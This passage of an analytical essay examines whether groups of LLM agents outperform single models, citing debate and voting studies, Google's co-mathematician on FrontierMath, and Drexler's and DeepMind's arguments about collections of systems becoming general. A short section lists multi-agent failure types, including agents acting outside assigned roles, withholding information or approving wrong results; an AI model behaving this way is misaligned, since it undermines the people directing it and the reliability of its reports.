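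With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debating agents averaged 37.0% and a single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the single agent scored 39.0% and the debaters 38.0%. At every budget above the smallest, a single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with it.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory: a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that has all the material and uses it perfectly should therefore do at least as well as one that reads only other agents' summaries. Real models don't use long or cluttered material perfectly, so a group could still do better by dividing it into manageable pieces. Their theory allows for groups to catch up this way.

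#### Talking or voting?

Debate among five agents can look useful because a majority vote on five answers is often better than one answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine published studies to separate the effect of debate from that of having more answers. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten a single attempt by one model. When the group was compared with several independent attempts instead, it was no longer ahead in 53 of those 123 cases.

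The clearest case is an experiment by Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model and a benchmark, a single attempt scored 67.0% and a debate between five agents scored 71.5%. A simple vote on the agents' pre-debate answers scored 74.7%, so the discussion made the result worse.

Across the nine studies, groups scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single-model baselines that used repeated attempts or matched resources. Six of the studies were sceptical audits, so the average doesn't describe groups in general. The reanalysis also includes the work of Kim and colleagues and of Tran and Kiela, so it doesn't independently support their findings.

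Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of why discussion can hurt. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Accuracy then moves towards

a ÷ (a + b)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, accuracy moves towards 75%. After one round of discussion, agents that start at 60% rise to 66%, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. This is one possible reason for Kim and colleagues' threshold, although a stronger model might also be better at recognising a good argument, which would change a and b.

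Agents rarely replace a right answer with a wrong one when they have a reliable outside test, such as running a program and keeping a revision only if it works. They are less protected against this mistake when they debate a question that has no such test.

### How much did Anthropic's agents gain from extra tokens?

The best-known result in favour of groups comes from a developer, Anthropic, which in 2025 built a research system in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The group divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed.

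Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. The 90.2% gain comes from a different test, so the 80% figure can't be applied to it. Measuring the tokens' share of that gain would require giving a single Opus 4 as many tokens as the group used.

The group probably used several times as many tokens as a single agent would have. According to *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work*, a blog post that summarises Anthropic's figures, an ordinary agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. A customer who needs the list of board members today may gladly pay for the extra tokens. But a single agent could have done each search, so the group's advantage was that it could do many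 at once.

### When no agent has all the evidence

A more direct test of whether a group can exceed its members gives each member only part of the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a test with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The agents had to choose among four candidates. All five knew four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also knew two of six further facts that favoured the right one, so together they had enough evidence to find the answer.

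| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| Debate in which messages came from unrelated problems | 24.8% |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% |
| Vote by the five agents without discussion | 7.7% |

Debate did better than voting but worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of the problems. Most agents began by favouring the wrong candidate, and an agent almost never changed its choice when the other four agreed with it. Replacing the real messages with irrelevant ones broke up this agreement, and that seems to have helped more than the information in the real messages did.

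DeepSeek-R1 14B, a small reasoning model, got every answer right when it had all the evidence and none when the evidence was divided among agents. It did most of its reasoning where the other agents couldn't read it. The experiment didn't include a leading model from 2026, which might share its evidence more fully. But the result shows that a group can have all the knowledge a task needs and still fail to combine it, just as a single model can fail to combine skills it learned separately.

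### How groups fail

Cemri and colleagues studied failures more broadly in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their collection covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks, and they sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same classification, gives examples of each:

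- Poor system design: an agent ignores the task's instructions or acts outside its assigned role.
- Misalignment between agents: an agent drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores a colleague's input or guesses when it should ask.
- Poor checking: the group stops too early or approves a wrong result.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in groups of agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one, criticism from other agents made a minority abandon a correct view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. More discussion caused the first failure, but more questioning might have prevented the second, so no single amount of communication suits every group.

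Clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to fix these problems in an early version of the study, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that better models won't be enough either, because a badly organised group of capable members can still fail. They were judging systems available in 2025. Better models should at least follow instructions and check results more reliably, even if they can't make up for a bad division of labour.

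### A group that a newer model overtook

Google's AI co-mathematician shows what a carefully organised group of agents can add to one model, and how long the advantage may last. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a workbench for research mathematicians. A project coordinator agrees on goals with the user and assigns each one to another coordinator, which can call on agents to search the literature, write code or construct proofs. The agents exchange messages and save their work in shared files, and reviewers look for mistakes.

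In one example, a mathematician wanted an upper limit on the area of a "sofa" that can turn both left and right around corners in a corridor. One part of the group of agents looked for methods in earlier papers. Another used Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system, to prove that a planned calculation would give a valid limit, then had a coding agent write the program. A third part ran the program on many machines. Zheng and colleagues found that the agents needed clear ways to communicate and report problems to a coordinator. This finding is consistent with the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded.

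In May 2026 the co-mathematician, a group of agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, was reported to have solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a Tier 4 contributor, describes the tier's problems as ones that a professional mathematician might work on or give to an advanced postdoctoral researcher. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19%, or about nine problems, so the group solved about 14 more without any special training of the model.

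This gain is much larger than those in most of the controlled experiments, but grouping the agents doesn't explain all of it. The system also had specialised search tools and could run large programs, and Zheng and colleagues used extra computation for checking. Measuring the value of the group would require comparing it with a single Gemini agent that had the same tools and computation.

In June, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems after finding errors in 42% of all problems in the benchmark. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, as the news outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The difference between 48 and 97.6 is not a reliable measure of progress. If the original answer key was wrong on some problems, correct solutions were marked wrong, and both of Google's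 scores may be too low.

Even so, within four months a newer model seems to have made the group unnecessary for this kind of problem. Similarly, in programming, OpenAI's general model o3 outscored an earlier model that relied on elaborate contest software. On the corrected set, a group built around Astra could gain at most one problem, so Tier 4 can no longer show whether grouping helps.

The co-mathematician might still improve a stronger model's results on harder problems. Its design doesn't depend on a particular version of Gemini, and early users solved open problems with it. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that groups help most when a task is hard for one agent and easy to divide. As models improve, fewer existing tasks will be that hard, but people can attempt more ambitious ones. Researchers could test whether the group still helps by running the stronger model alone and in the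 group on the same unsolved problems, with equal computation.

### Does it help if the agents are different?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what voting can correct. If three agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, a majority is right

0.8^3 + (3 × 0.8^2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

of the time. If all three always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Different models could therefore make a better group than copies, provided their errors really differ.

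Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report a large benefit from diversity among agents. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on seven benchmarks, and in some groups also gave each agent a different persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. Sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3% when they voted. Four agents based on different models scored 67.3%, and two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7%.

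This comparison favours the mixed groups, because the 65.3% is an average over the three models. Suppose the models score 50%, 60% and 85% on their own, for an average of 65%. A mixed group that mostly follows the best model would beat that average even if the other two added nothing.

Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, used a stricter baseline. They chose the best of 11 small models for each of seven benchmarks and asked it each question three times.

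| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best model, sampled three times | 71.9% |
| Three different models, chosen for quality | 74.7% |
| Three different models, chosen for quality and different errors | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o, a larger model, alone | 79.1% |

Using three good models added 2.8 points, and choosing models that make different errors added another 0.8. On six further benchmarks, choosing models this way added only 0.3. Teng and colleagues also found that the strongest models tended to be the most alike, so a developer who wants more variety may have to accept a weaker model. Their best small team still scored below GPT-4o.

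Other tests of mixed groups found little or no gain in accuracy. When Kim and colleagues mixed models under an orchestrator for web research, the groups scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups made only of the stronger model. Mixed groups without an orchestrator gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with a Qwen model and found that their errors overlapped less, but voting accuracy improved by only 0.3 points.

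Differences between the models may matter more when a task has no single right answer. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of different models produced a wider range of ideas than groups built on one model, though more varied ideas aren't necessarily better.

All these groups combined general models that could each attempt the whole task. Specialists such as a translation model and a medical-image model differ much more, and one can supply an ability that the other lacks entirely. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the benefit of combining specialists, which depends on whether the group sends each part of a task to the right member and passes on the result intact.

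Mixed groups can also save money. *Dr. MAS* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three agents together to answer questions using search. Keeping the larger model as the verifier and replacing the other two with models less than half the size cut the cost by 41.8% with almost no loss in performance. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. Their agents were not trained together, which may be why a strong orchestrator could not make up for weaker workers.

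## Could a collection of narrow systems be generally intelligent?

Two proposals hold that a collection of narrow systems could be generally intelligent. Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services model describes general intelligence as a growing collection of services, each limited to one kind of task. Patchwork AGI is the hypothesis that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. Most experiments on groups of agents can't show whether narrow systems could add up to a general one, because they use general models that could each attempt the whole task.

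### Comprehensive AI services

In the 2019 report that followed his talk, Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. One of his examples is translation, where the system takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. The system may need to know a lot of history or chemistry to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only for translating.

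Any list of services will have gaps. Drexler's answer is that one of the services develops new ones. He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and argues that a collection can have this ability even if no member does, because the work divides into separate jobs:

1. Interpret the client's request and ask about anything unclear.
2. Suggest ways to meet it.
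3. Build and test a new system.
4. Monitor the system in use and upgrade it.

Suppose a hospital wants a program to count parasites in blood samples, and no existing service can count them. One service works out what the hospital needs, another proposes a design, a third trains the program on labelled samples, and a fourth checks its counts. The collection now has a new ability, although the services that built the program haven't changed. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that "comprehensive" therefore has the role in describing such a collection that "general" has in AGI.

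Running services in sequence also lets a collection do more than its list of services suggests. With 20 services, there are 8,000 ways (20 × 20 × 20) to run three in a row. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as embeddings, so that software can match each task to suitable services. That should work when one service fits the task. It is less clear that matching would find the one useful sequence among 8,000 for a task nobody had planned for, and finding that sequence is much of the intelligent work.

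Drexler thinks a single general agent would add little to a collection of narrow systems, because the collection could already develop any service people wanted from the agent. Separate parts are also easier to test, replace and check against one another. He still expects somebody to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. It argues that a network of agents with different skills and tools might reach that level before any single agent does. Each agent would pass a task to the agent best suited to it, or split the task up if no agent could do it alone.

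Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a group of AI agents can do financial analysis although none of its members can. In their example, Agent A directs the work on a financial report. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D writes code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results.

That conclusion depends on giving each agent only some of the tools. An agent with search, a document reader and a code interpreter could attempt the whole report. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, dividing the work among agents greatly improved performance on financial analysis, but single agents could already do that kind of analysis.

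Tomašev and colleagues expect specialist agents to remain in use because the leading models are too expensive for most jobs. Even if those models become much cheaper, a specialist may still cost slightly less. Agents need shared protocols, such as MCP, to find and use one another's skills. If agents remain expensive to connect and deploy, the network will stay sparse, and general intelligence will take longer to emerge from it.

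Patchwork AGI could arrive gradually as agents acquire skills, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. In the sudden case, the specialists stay the same and the new orchestrator supplies what the network was missing, so it would be odd to credit the specialists alone with the generality. Patchwork AGI might even emerge without an orchestrator, if agents can find one another and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

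People could also fill gaps in the network. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this might make the idea trivial, since a group that includes a person may easily reach general intelligence. They would still count the network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals and people did only narrow or physical jobs.

The proposed sign of patchwork AGI is a network that routinely solves tasks its members can't solve alone, over a broad enough range of subjects. But a network could pass this test if it had one nearly general agent and a few specialists to cover its weaknesses. The hypothesis requires only that no agent be fully general, which is a much weaker condition than every agent being narrow. Patchwork AGI could therefore emerge without showing that narrow systems can add up to a general one.

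### Would one integrated system do better?

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI systems which only give answers will lose out to systems that also act. Part of the argument is economic. If people account for a share p of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most

1 ÷ p

times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person causes half the delay in a trading decision, so even an instantaneous program could only double the speed. Chess went a similar way. Teams of people and programs used to benefit from human judgement, but by about 2007 they increasingly lost through human mistakes.

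Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to work on a problem. It can also choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool that cannot act.

This is a good reason to expect companies to take people out of the process. It is a weaker objection to comprehensive AI services, because services can act too. Drexler includes task-focused agents among them, and one service could choose the training data for another. Gwern compares systems that act with systems that don't, which leaves open whether one agent or many should act.

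In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) objects more directly that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. He accepts that an AGI might have separate modules, but doubts that people can design the modules and the connections between them as well as training can.

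Other tasks, such as Kim and colleagues' financial analyses, divide well. But a generally intelligent collection would have to handle both kinds of task, so at least some of its members would need to manage large, indivisible tasks alone, and those members would not be very narrow.

### Can the collection learn?

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a fixed set of specialists has little intelligence by this definition. Drexler also separates learning from competence, but his model includes the services that develop the specialists. The service that develops translators does the learning, while each translator can stay the same between releases. The service can collect data from every copy in use and then build a better version. A fair test of the collection would therefore include its development services, which would still have to learn efficiently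 to meet Chollet's definition.

Cao and colleagues' coding agents acted as a small development service, turning labelled scans into segmentation programs, but they couldn't reliably judge their own revisions. A collection of systems that can't tell whether a new service works may add services without becoming more capable. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) likewise rejects the common inference that general superintelligence will follow soon after AI systems automate AI research.

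Ngo also objected that an overseer would need a broad understanding of the world to combine narrow services for a new task. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, he wrote, their real disagreement was about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

The hospital example shows why this is hard to avoid. The service that interprets requests must understand a request about parasites today and perhaps one about payroll tomorrow, so it needs broad knowledge even though its job is limited. Drexler accepts this because he thinks a service can have very broad knowledge and still do a bounded task. A collection of such services could well be general, but that would only weakly support the idea that systems with narrow abilities can become general by sharing them.

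### Was the generality already in the parts?

Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If legal and medical services both need to read, reason and plan, a single system that provides both services avoids building those abilities twice. Drexler expected services to share some components, such as knowledge of physical principles, which would also avoid duplication. But as more abilities move into shared components, the collection becomes more like a general system with specialists attached.

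According to Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, AI went in roughly this direction. Drexler published his report shortly before OpenAI's GPT-2, and it didn't discuss foundation models, another name for large base models. Barnett gives an example with invented costs:

| | One task | Ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model for each task, at $1 trillion each | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
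| Train one base model for $999 billion, then adapt it for $1 billion per task | $1 trillion | $1.009 trillion |

The first task takes the same resources with or without a shared base model, but the next nine take almost none with one. Developers therefore have a strong reason to build a general model first. In Drexler's model, "general intelligence" describes the whole collection of services, whereas in Barnett's it describes the base model, which can transfer its knowledge to almost any task.

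Barnett still expected specialists, because general models cost more to run. A developer might shrink a model that only has to translate, but keep a model as general as possible if it has to run a company. If specialists come about this way, developers have given up some generality in each one to save money. Connecting the specialists could restore some of that generality, but the developers already had it in the models they started from. TranslateGemma and MedGemma 1.5 fit this account, since both descend from Gemma 3.

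Readers disagreed about how much of Drexler's model still applied after this change. One commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* said that AI could have become a field of separate services that people combine like other software, but that by 2023 it had three big laboratories with three big foundation models. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service, and that general models could take on specialised jobs, much as human assistants do even though they can do many other things.

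Drexler accepted in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened, but did not defeat, his argument that a single general system would be more complex than a set of services. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, but he still saw no persuasive case that they would be more valuable.

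Drexler's later work includes general models in the collection. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) describes models that direct specialised agents, and treats being a generalist as one more specialised role. This describes many current agent systems well, but a collection that includes a generalist can't show that narrow systems alone would have been enough. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and argues that people can direct it through structured workflows. That is mainly a proposal for organising capable AI, and it could be right even if all the capability came from one general model.

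Human organisations don't settle the question either. Tomašev and colleagues compare a network of agents to a company or a research institution, which can solve problems that no employee could solve alone. But every employee is already generally intelligent, so such organisations only show that generally intelligent members can achieve more together.

The brain is a better example, because no single region can do everything a person can. It suggests that fairly specialised parts can produce general intelligence. However, the regions of a brain develop together and adapt to one another from the start, whereas people would have to connect a translator and a medical-image model after building them separately.

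### How the forecasts have held up

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues supported their case by pointing to the limits of single agents, noting that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

In May 2026, the research organisation METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That is more than five times as long as the horizon of most models a few months earlier, though Mythos Preview is one of the best models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A long horizon in software doesn't make a model general, and Tomašev and colleagues had other evidence of uneven abilities,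 such as models that solve very hard problems but make trivial mistakes on easy ones.

The longer horizon still matters, because patchwork AGI requires the network to become general before any of its members does. Progress in single models doesn't rule this out, since better members will usually make a better network too. But the network has to stay ahead of single models, and groups don't always do so. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, a single newer model overtook Google's group of mathematical agents within about four months.

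#### Who is automating AI research?

Drexler expected developers to automate AI research piece by piece, with specialised tools for jobs such as designing training algorithms, creating benchmarks and searching for better architectures. People would gradually move from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating results. He thought this process might produce general-purpose agents that transform themselves, but wouldn't need them as components.

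The laboratories' own reports from 2026 support part of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the exact share is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

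OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

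Drexler seems to have been right about how AI development would be organised. Automation has come in steps, and people now direct more and code less. Today's models also help to build their successors, which is closer to his picture than to an agent that rewrites itself. He was less accurate about the tools. He expected a variety of specialised systems, but at Anthropic one family of general models writes most of the code and leads a growing share of the research.

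His definition of a service concerns what a system does rather than how it works, so a general model can count as providing a bounded service whenever it gets a bounded task. This reading would protect his forecast, but almost any way of automating research would then fit the forecast, whether or not narrow systems can do the work. Ngo worried in 2019 that "service" could become as vague as "AGI" once AI systems were much more powerful.

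### Replacing the orchestrator

One experiment could help show where a collection's generality comes from. Researchers would test the collection on tasks that no component was made for, changing only the orchestrator. The orchestrator would be a strong general model in one version, a small model in another, and a set of simple rules in a third, such as sending each task to the component with the most similar description. The researchers would also test the strong model without the components.

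The table gives invented success rates for three possible outcomes.

| System | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model with components | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Strong model alone | 20% | 65% | 20% |
| Simple rules with components | 65% | 10% | 10% |

All three collections look equally capable when a strong model is in charge. In outcome 1, simple rules do almost as well in its place, so most of the ability comes from the components and how they fit together. This would be good evidence that a collection of narrow systems can be generally intelligent. In outcome 2, the strong model does almost as well without the components, so it was already general. In outcome 3, neither the model nor the components can do much alone, which would support the more modest claim that specialists can greatly extend a general model.

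The experiment would need several precautions:

- The components must really be narrow. A general model with instructions to act as an accountant can still do many other things, so replacing the orchestrator wouldn't remove the general ability from the collection.
- The orchestrator shouldn't have a code interpreter unless the researchers also test it with the interpreter alone. A strong model could use one to write the missing component.
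- The programmers must write the simple rules before they know the tasks. Otherwise, they could put their own understanding of the tasks into the rules.
- Each version should have the same budget.

Guo and colleagues' work on shared skill libraries resembles half of this experiment, because it kept the library fixed and varied only the model in charge. On ALFWorld, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 41.8 percentage points without the library to 8.3 with it, so the choice of model mattered much less once the components were good enough. On realistic websites, the gap shrank only from 22.4 points to 19.0.

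The contrast suggests that components can replace a capable orchestrator on predictable tasks, but less predictable tasks still depend on the orchestrator. It can't show what would happen on new kinds of task, because Guo and colleagues built each library from the same kinds of task they tested it on. Every orchestrator, even the smallest, was a general language model.

Kim and colleagues found that strong workers matter more than a strong orchestrator, but their workers were general models too. A capable worker can correct for a poor plan or do most of the task itself. Specialists such as TranslateGemma and MedGemma would be much less able to do this, so a weak orchestrator would probably reduce their performance more.
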